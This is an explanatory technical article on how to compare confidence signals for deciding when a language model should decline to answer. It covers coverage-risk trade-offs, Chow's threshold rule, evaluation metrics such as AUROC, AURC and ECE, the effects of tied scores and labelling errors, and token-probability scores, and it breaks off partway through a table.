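# Comparing confidence signals for deciding when a language model should decline to answer

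## Declining to answer by thresholding a confidence score

A large language model is a program that answers a question by writing a continuation of it. The answer is usually fluent whether or not it is right, and researchers call plausible but false answers hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, or declining to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists three grounds for abstention: the question may be ambiguous or have no answer, the model may not know the answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Thresholding a confidence score addresses missing knowledge. This method gives each answer a confidence signal, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, and withholds answers whose number falls below a set threshold.

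### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model uses the question and the text written so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

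The model computes these probabilities from the input through a few dozen layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's internal activations, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record them.

The two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called the temperature controlling how random the draw is. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model asked for the capital of Australia puts 0.8 on "Canberra" and 0.2 on "Sydney", a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 raises "Canberra" to about 0.94, and 2 lowers it to about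 0.67. Some confidence signals use sampling even when the user sees only the greedy answer, because the variation among samples helps show how confident the model is in that answer.

### Selective answering, coverage and risk

In selective answering, the system generates an answer and returns it only if its confidence score is at or above a threshold. Otherwise, the system declines. The idea predates language models by decades. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought it to deep image classifiers, and the paper's two performance measures, coverage and risk, remain standard. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

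In an invented example, a model answers ten questions with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.52, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. The answers scored 0.80, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12 are wrong.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold always lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers risk, but it can also raise it. For example, going from 0.60 to 0.75 discards two correct answers and keeps the wrong answer scored 0.80, so risk goes up.

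Coverage and risk have to be considered together. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also far fewer correct ones (4.95% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at choosing which questions to decline, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures both models' risk at the same coverage, or compares their full curves of risk against coverage.

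### The contrast with training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". R-Tuning, an early method, fine-tunes a model on correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the original model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. TruthRL, a later method, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

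The drawback is that training fixes the answer rate. Changing the reward for abstaining gave little control over this rate when Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. When abstaining was penalized as much as a mistake (−1), the model answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, then changed very little as the reward rose to 0. In their main experiments, which covered three models and three question sets, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 produced coverages less than five percentage points apart in eight of nine cases. Adding a threshold to a model trained this way can only reduce coverage, because it cannot recover answers the model never wrote.

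Wen and colleagues also report studies in which fine-tuning models to abstain made them refuse questions they could have answered. They describe a disagreement over whether the skill carries over to new tasks. The R-Tuning paper argues that it does, while another group found that it transferred poorly across domains and models. These problems don't show that selective answering makes fewer mistakes at the same coverage, a comparison that comes later. But its threshold can be adjusted, so one model can serve a quiz game and a medical helpdesk with different tolerances for error.

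### Where the threshold should lie if the score were a probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and declining earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-2) = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive only when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.8 answering gains 0.4 points on average, and at p = 0.6 it loses 0.2. In the ten-question case above, answering everything would earn 6 − 8 = −2 points, while answering only at scores above 2/3 would earn 5 − 2 = 3.

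The same calculation works for any payoffs. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and declining earns d, then answering pays when

$$p > \frac{b+d}{a+b}.$$

The rule picks the better option for each question separately, so no other rule using the same probabilities can do better on average. It is credited to Chow's work on pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule in terms of losses. If the loss is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and c for a refusal, the system should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − c. The payoffs of +1, −2 and 0 can be converted to this form by subtracting each from the best payoff, +1, and dividing by 3, which gives losses of 0, 1 and 1/3. So c is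 1/3 and the threshold is again 2/3.

A test designer can also start with a threshold t and choose the penalty for a wrong answer that makes it optimal. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, that penalty is t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing is always at least as good as declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them does not reward abstaining.

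### Why thresholds come from held-out data

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is correct, and no available signal supplies it reliably. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that such probabilities are hard to estimate with deep networks even in ordinary classification. In language models, calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies, depends on the stage of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the initial training on text pushes a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could still lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later reinforcement learning has other goals and can undo this. The paper reprints OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Some signals are also not on a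 scale from 0 to 1. An average log-probability, for instance, is never above zero, so a threshold of 2/3 would reject every answer.

Selective answering can work without true probabilities, though. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that answers more likely to be right get higher scores. Squaring every score in the ten-question case would keep the answers in the same order, so the same pairs of coverage and risk would be attainable, but at different thresholds. Somebody therefore has to find the threshold by experiment.

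Developers usually start with a set of questions with known answers, kept apart from any data used to build the signal. They run the model on these questions, give each answer a confidence score, mark it right or wrong, and look for a suitable cut-off. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, fix a target risk and take the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions within it. For a target of 20%, the ten questions above would give a threshold of 0.70. Setting a target risk also avoids having to assign a value to each outcome, which is often difficult, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver.

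Alternatively, the developer can fix the coverage and accept whatever risk results, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats as a separate problem. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require labeled answers. To answer 80% of questions, the developer can collect scores on a sample of questions and set the threshold just above the lowest fifth. Measuring the resulting risk still requires labels.

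A threshold chosen this way depends partly on which examples happened to be in the sample. Six answers with one mistake give an observed risk of 17%, but a standard binomial calculation puts the 95% upper limit on the true risk at about 58%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this by searching for a threshold whose upper limit on risk, not just its observed error rate, meets the target. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to check it. With a target risk of 2%, the classifier answered on 85% of the second group and got 1.5% of those answers wrong. The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which may not be true of the questions users ask a language model.

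### Five families of signal

The signals require different kinds of access to the model. Some need only its text, some need its token probabilities, and some need its weights, the numbers that define the model, to record its activations.

- **Token probabilities:** the system combines the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, which takes access to those probabilities but no labelled data.
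- **P(True):** the system shows the model its proposed answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability on "True" as the score, which again takes token probabilities and no labels.
- **Stated confidence:** the prompt asks the model to write down how sure it is, as a number or a phrase, which takes only text and no labels.
- **Agreement among samples:** the system draws several answers and measures how often they agree, or computes semantic entropy by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups, which can be done from text alone and without labels.
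- **Probes:** a small classifier learns to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct, which takes the weights and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

A developer needs labels to set a threshold for a target risk, whichever family of confidence signals they use. Only probes also need labels to produce the signal in the first place, because they have to be trained.

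### The questions, and what makes a domain unfamiliar

The experiments often use the same few question sets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short factual answers. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. PopQA contains questions generated from a database about single facts on people, places and works, many of them obscure. SciQ contains school-level science questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college mathematics. Experimenters often use the first three in a closed-book setting, where the model must answer from its training alone. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters on short questions like these. Phillips and colleagues, for example, used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and caution that larger frontier models may fail in different ways.

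A question can be "unfamiliar" in two senses. It may differ from the questions used to fit the signal or its threshold. For example, SciQ is out-of-distribution for a probe trained on TriviaQA, even if the model knows school science well. Or the question may lie beyond what the model knows, as an obscure TriviaQA question may, even though it is in-distribution for that probe. Below, "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" always refer to the data used to fit the signal or its threshold. A signal that isn't trained, such as stated confidence, can still fail when the domain changes, because its threshold was set using particular data.

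In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a BERT-based system that picked answers out of a given passage. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on a mixture of that set and another. The system assigned too high a probability to its chosen answers on the unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold let through too many wrong answers to those questions. Such systems still get a fair share of unfamiliar questions right, so declining all of them would also discard correct answers. The task is to predict whether this particular model would get a question wrong, which is different from detecting questions that nobody could answer from the passage.

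## How to tell whether one signal abstains better than another

Two signals are easiest to compare when they score the same answers. Suppose a model answers ten new questions, six of them correctly, and two signals each rank the answers from most to least confident. If 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one, signal A's order is 1110101010 and signal B's is 0111111000. A starts with three correct answers and then alternates between wrong and correct. B puts one wrong answer first, followed by all six correct answers and then the other three wrong ones.

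### AUROC and risk at a given coverage

The most common measure in papers on confidence signals is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define it for uncertainty scores. For a confidence score s, with h = 1 for a correct answer and h = 0 for a wrong one, it becomes

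$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid h_i = 1,\ h_j = 0).$$

A tied pair counts as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In A's order, the wrong answers have 3, 4, 5 and 6 correct answers above them, so 18 pairs are in the right order. In B's order, they have 0, 6, 6 and 6, which also puts 18 pairs in the right order. Both signals have an AUROC of 18/24 = 0.75.

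They would behave quite differently as abstention triggers, however.

| Coverage | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

A is better for a developer who wants to answer three questions in ten, and B is better for one who wants to answer seven in ten. The better signal also depends on the target risk. If at most 20% of the answers may be wrong, A allows five answers and B allows seven. If at most 10% may be wrong, A still allows three, but B's risk never falls below 1/7, so a system using B would have to decline every question. A claim that one signal is better than another therefore needs to specify an operating point, meaning a particular coverage or target risk.

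Phillips and colleagues found such a floor when they tested Ministral 8B, an open model, on biomedical questions. The entropy-based signals they tested could not bring the error rate below 15% without giving up nearly all coverage. They argue that a good AUROC can hide this kind of failure, which matters most where errors are least tolerable. A simple precaution is to also report risk at fixed coverages, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does at 80% and 90%.

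### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers who don't have one application in mind often average over all coverages. AURC is the area under the curve of risk against coverage. For N answers without tied scores, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}, \qquad R_{(i)} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_{(j)},$$

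where e is 1 if the j-th most confident answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. R is then the risk when the system returns only its i most confident answers. For A the ten risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 2/6, 2/7, 3/8, 3/9 and 4/10, with an average of about 0.22. For B the average is about 0.36.

B does worse because of its first answer. A mistake in first place enters all ten risks, while a mistake in last place enters only one. In general, a mistake at rank j adds

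$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to the AURC. With ten answers that comes to 0.29 for first place and 0.01 for last, so one mistake accounts for most of B's 0.36. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the continuous version, in which each mistake has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weight grows without limit towards the most confident answers. AURC thus rewards signals that do well at low coverage, and it would point a developer who plans to answer 70% of questions to the wrong signal here.

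Papers also compute the area in different ways. *Knowing When Not to Answer* joins the points of the curve with straight lines (trapezoidal integration). For the ten answers, from 10% coverage upwards, this gives 0.20 for A and 0.29 for B. With thousands of answers and no ties, the two methods give nearly the same area.

AURC depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on the ranking. An AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect ranking of an error-prone model's answers or, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out, from a random ranking of the answers of a model that is wrong 5% of the time. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one. If r is the error rate without abstention, that ranking has

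$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{rN}\frac{i}{N(1-r)+i} \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r), \qquad \text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}.$$

For the ten answers, the exact sum is 0.113 (the approximation, meant for large sets, gives 0.093). Subtracting the exact sum gives an E-AURC of about 0.11 for A and 0.24 for B. This can't change how two signals rank on the same answers, but it makes comparisons between models fairer.

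The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, goes further and puts signals on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. It starts from the curve of average answer quality against the share of answers rejected:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

PRR can use a graded quality score, so it also works when answers are not simply right or wrong. When every answer is either right or wrong and the curve covers every rejection rate, the formula reduces to (r − AURC)/(r − AURC\*), which gives 0.63 for A and 0.15 for B. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* reverses this scale, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

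### Why good calibration does not make a good trigger

AUROC, AURC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures compare their values with observed accuracy, which matters to a user who reads "90% confident" and wants to know what it means. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

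where acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf is their average confidence. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015). Ten bins of equal width are still a usual choice, for instance in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026).

Suppose A and B both give 0.9 to their top five answers and 0.5 to the other five. For each signal, four of the top five and two of the bottom five are correct, so ECE is ½·|0.8 − 0.9| + ½·|0.4 − 0.5| = 0.10 for both. The order of answers inside a bin has no effect on ECE, so the score does not reflect that B puts a wrong answer at the top of its ranking.

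A signal can also get a perfect ECE without separating correct answers from wrong ones. If it gives all ten answers a score of 0.6, ECE is zero because 60% of them are correct, but any threshold accepts either all ten or none. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the same case with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. A score fixed at the base rate of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance.

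Real signals show the same mismatch between calibration (ECE) and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports results for two signals built on repeated samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model. On one benchmark, BSDetector had a better ECE than SelfCheckGPT (0.16 against 0.29), but its AUROC was 0.45, which is worse than chance, while SelfCheckGPT's was 0.80. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (Amazon) included a baseline of uniformly random scores in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. With Qwen3-32B, this baseline had a lower ECE than five of the six real signals.

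Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer can fit a rescaling on labeled answers that lowers ECE, but it leaves the scores in the same order, so it can't improve a bad ranking.

The Brier score combines calibration with separation. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, and when answers fall into groups that share a score it splits into three parts:

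$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(s_i - h_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Here n is the number of answers in a group, s is their score, a is the share that are correct, and ā is the accuracy over all answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy, so it is the same for every signal on the same answers.

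The scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have a reliability of 0.01, a resolution of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. The constant score of 0.6 has a reliability and resolution of 0 and the same uncertainty, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. The Brier score therefore ranks the useful signal above the useless one, whereas ECE did the opposite. The Brier score alone can still mislead, because a signal may have better reliability but worse resolution than another, and resolution is what matters for abstention.

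### Whether a system delivers the risk it promises

A developer who sets a threshold for 10% risk will want to know how far the actual risk will be from 10%. Phillips and colleagues measure this with target calibration error:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim\mathcal{A}}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha|\,\bigr],$$

where α is the target and R is the risk on test questions after tuning the threshold for that target on other questions. They average over targets from 5% to 30%. If a system aimed at 10% and 20% gets 6% and 28% of its answers wrong, the misses are 4 and 8 points and the TCE is 0.06.

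TCE penalizes a system for being safer than the target, and it ignores coverage, so it needs to be reported with a measure such as E-AURC. When the system declines everything, risk is undefined, and Phillips and colleagues substitute the error rate without abstention. Under that rule, signal B, which declines everything at a 10% target, would be assigned a 40% risk, 30 points above the target, even though it gave no wrong answers. TCE also depends on the questions used for tuning, so a change of domain can raise it even if the signal's formula stays the same.

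### Tied scores

Many signals take only a few values, which affects both the choice of threshold and the areas under curves. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify texts from four collections and compared several confidence signals. One collection consists of 872 sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative. Qwen stated only eight different confidence values for these sentences, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of them. With one threshold, Qwen declined 23.6% of the sentences and was 97.9% accurate on the rest. With the next available threshold, it declined 39.7% and was 98.7% accurate, and no threshold gave a result between these two.

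The study's main measure is AUARC, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of items rejected. AUARC equals 1 − AURC if no scores are tied and the area is summed as in the AURC formula. Tied scores leave gaps between the available thresholds, which the evaluator has to fill by interpolation. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between points, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next available threshold. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the system rejects everything.

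The ten answers show how much this choice can matter:

| Scores | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A with two values, 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A with ten distinct values | 0.80 | 0.78 |

For the constant score, linear interpolation draws a line from 60% accuracy with nothing rejected to 100% with everything rejected. No threshold produces the points in between, so the line makes the signal appear to separate correct answers from incorrect ones when it can't.

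In the Amazon study, this choice turned the ranking upside down. These are the averages for Qwen over the four collections:

| Signal | Linear (rank) | Stepwise (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency, four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, with two best guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Stated confidence, average of four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
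| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Sampling consistency fell from the best signal to the worst. Four samples allow at most four levels of agreement, so large groups of answers share a score. Token probabilities rarely tie, and their result didn't change. With Claude, whose token probabilities were unavailable, consistency fell from first to last among the four remaining signals.

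Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. They found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier papers, mostly because a standard software library uses it by default. They also classify random tie-breaking, which the LM-Polygraph toolkit uses, as approximately linear. That seems too harsh for the end of the curve, where randomly ordering the top group gives that group's accuracy rather than a rise to 100%. For A with two values, random tie-breaking gives an expected AUARC of 0.73, closer to the stepwise 0.70 than to the linear 0.80.

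The study also offers a remedy for sparse stated confidences, which is to average over all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digits it wrote. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630 and reduced the share of sentences declined to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%. The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. All these results come from classification with a fixed list of labels, so the effect may differ in size on open questions.

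### How the labels can change the ranking

Every measure so far requires knowing which answers are correct. With thousands of free-form answers, researchers usually check correctness with a program that compares each answer with a short reference. The program may count shared words (ROUGE-L finds the longest shared sequence of words), use an entailment model to test whether the reference implies the answer, or use another language model to judge the answer.

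*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same signals with two sets of labels. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, perplexity, which comes from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L labels, slightly ahead of semantic entropy at 0.836. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, the order reversed, with perplexity falling to 0.584 and semantic entropy to 0.729. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, semantic entropy led under both sets of labels.

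Purely random labelling errors would not cause this. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label flips with probability p, independently of the answer, the expected AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\cdot\text{AUROC} + p.$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, every signal with an AUROC of 0.75 drops to 0.70, and the order of the signals doesn't change. Errors that depend on the answer can change the order. Suppose the answer that B ranks first and A ranks last is correct, but the labelling program marked it wrong because it didn't recognize the phrasing. Correcting that one label raises B's AUROC from 0.75 to 1 and lowers A's from 0.75 to 0.57.

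Length is a common source of such errors. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower ones. The usual form of ROUGE-L also gives longer answers lower scores when the reference is only a word or two. A long correct answer then gets low confidence and is wrongly labelled incorrect, so the signal appears to have detected an error. Santilli and colleagues tested eight signals with seven labelling methods on four models and four question sets, and found that the ranking changed with the labels. Answer length alone was a competitive signal under labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models judged the answers. Of the labelling methods, model judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. They warn that a judge's errors may correlate with a signal's if the same model supplies both.

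Researchers can make a signal look better than it is, even unintentionally, through their choice of labelling method. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable labelling method for each signal in turn, perplexity's share of top-three places rose to 44%, from 12.5% under a reference that averaged over several judges. They recommend computing AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results.

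Model judges need checking too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 between two people. Between ROUGE-L and human labels it was 0.35 to 0.47, and only with ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.03 to 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 common in the literature. A strict entailment model reached 0.05 at most, and nearly all its errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations.

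Much of the trouble came from correct answers with extra detail. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer adds, truthfully, that the city became the capital because Sydney and Melbourne both wanted the role, a program that accepts only what the reference supports will reject it. One prompt told the judges to check for that support, and another told them to check only whether the answer was factually correct. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 99% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated, while the human annotator marked 51%. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 59%, and its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.62. The wording affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less.

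Valjakka and colleagues show that the labels can be wrong often enough, and in a consistent enough direction, to matter. They did not rank any confidence signals, so their study can't show how many published rankings would change. Label errors also affect more than rankings, because developers use the same kind of labels to train probes and set thresholds. With GPT-5.4's stricter labels, almost no threshold for Mistral-7B could have met a 20% target risk, however good the signal.

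## Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a confidence score based on those probabilities requires almost no extra computation. Versions of this score differ in which tokens they include and how they combine the probabilities into one number.

### From several probabilities to one score

For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer, MSP, is the product

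$$\text{MSP} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its MSP is their product, 0.36. Long answers score low even when every token has a high probability. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each give an MSP of 0.60.

Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

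The average log probability of the three tokens is −0.34. Its exponential, 0.71, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is one divided by that, 1.41. Ranking answers by any of these three numbers gives the same order (reversed for perplexity), so a developer can set an equivalent threshold on any of them.

The choice between MSP and the geometric mean can change which answers are accepted. Suppose the model answers another question with a single token of probability 0.6. An MSP threshold of 0.5 accepts this answer and rejects the three-token one. A geometric-mean threshold of 0.65 accepts the three-token answer and rejects the one-token answer. No MSP threshold could produce that result, because MSP ranks the one-token answer higher.

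Other scores also use the probabilities of tokens the model didn't pick. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, include mean token entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary at each position and averages over the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token that carries content. They take the 100 most probable candidates for that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

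$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i, \qquad \varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad K = 100.$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two tokens still scores 0.85, so the score isn't the probability of being right.

In multiple choice the model usually answers with a letter, which is a single token, so the question of length disappears. The score is the probability of the chosen letter, often rescaled over the letters on offer:

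$$s = \frac{p(\text{chosen letter} \mid x)}{\sum_{o} p(o \mid x)}.$$

If a model assigns probability 0.60 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.10 to C, 0.02 to D and the rest to other tokens, answer A's score is its share of the total probability on the four options, 0.60/0.92 ≈ 0.65.

### Confidence in a wording

On open questions, these scores measure how likely the model was to use a particular wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.50 and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.45. The right city has a total probability of 0.95, but neither answer has an MSP above 0.50. First-token entropy has the same problem here because the two answers start with different tokens. Semantic entropy avoids it by grouping answers with the same meaning.

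Filler words can distort the geometric mean upward or downward. If a model writes "The capital is Sydney" with a probability of 0.99 on each of the first three words and 0.30 on "Sydney", the geometric mean is 0.73, even though only "Sydney" answers the question. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe filler lowering the mean in a conversational version of Mistral-7B. It answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, where words like "The" and "official" had probabilities of roughly 0.70 to 0.85. Only 0.4% of its answers reached a geometric mean of 0.95, compared with 13.8% for the original model, which wrote about three tokens. Huang and colleagues argue that the conversational version was no less confident, because the entropy of its first token had fallen by 37%. This is weak evidence, because the first token of a full sentence is often just "The".

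The simplest remedy is to prompt for only the answer, such as the name of the person or place. Otherwise a program has to find the answer in the text. Gabriel and Wang skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". Welch and colleagues ask for a fixed final format and score only the tokens of the final answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the text after the label "Guess:". Such rules can introduce small errors. One of Kim and Kang's models tended to use bold type, and 342 of its 3,837 answers were scored with the asterisks included.

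### The same answer after different prompts

A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. Kim and Kang measured this effect in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. They used four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, four MMLU subjects without the answer options, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers.

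A prompt first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities after several different prompts. These are averages over the 20 combinations:

| Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
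| The question alone, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers. This was 0.134 higher than the AUROC of token probability measured after the bare question, and 0.055 lower than when token probability was measured after the original prompt. In all 20 combinations, token probability had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question. In eight of them, the context changed which signal had the higher AUROC, and the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

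The likely reason is format, because a chat model will often reply to a bare question with a sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. An instruction to keep the guess short removes most of this uncertainty about format. Kim and Kang's step-by-step changes to the prompt fit this explanation, though Kim and Kang don't attribute the effect to any single element. The instruction for a short guess raised AUROC by 0.109 to 0.173, depending on the order of the changes, while adding the request for a probability left it about the same or slightly lower.

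Calibration also changed, although token probability's average ECE was nearly the same after the bare question (0.309) as after the original prompt (0.308). The mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.287 on average, about the size of the gap after the bare question (0.304).

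Kim and Kang also varied the scoring in other ways. The table gives the average change in the gap between the two signals, first after the bare question and then after the original prompt:

| Change | ECE gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
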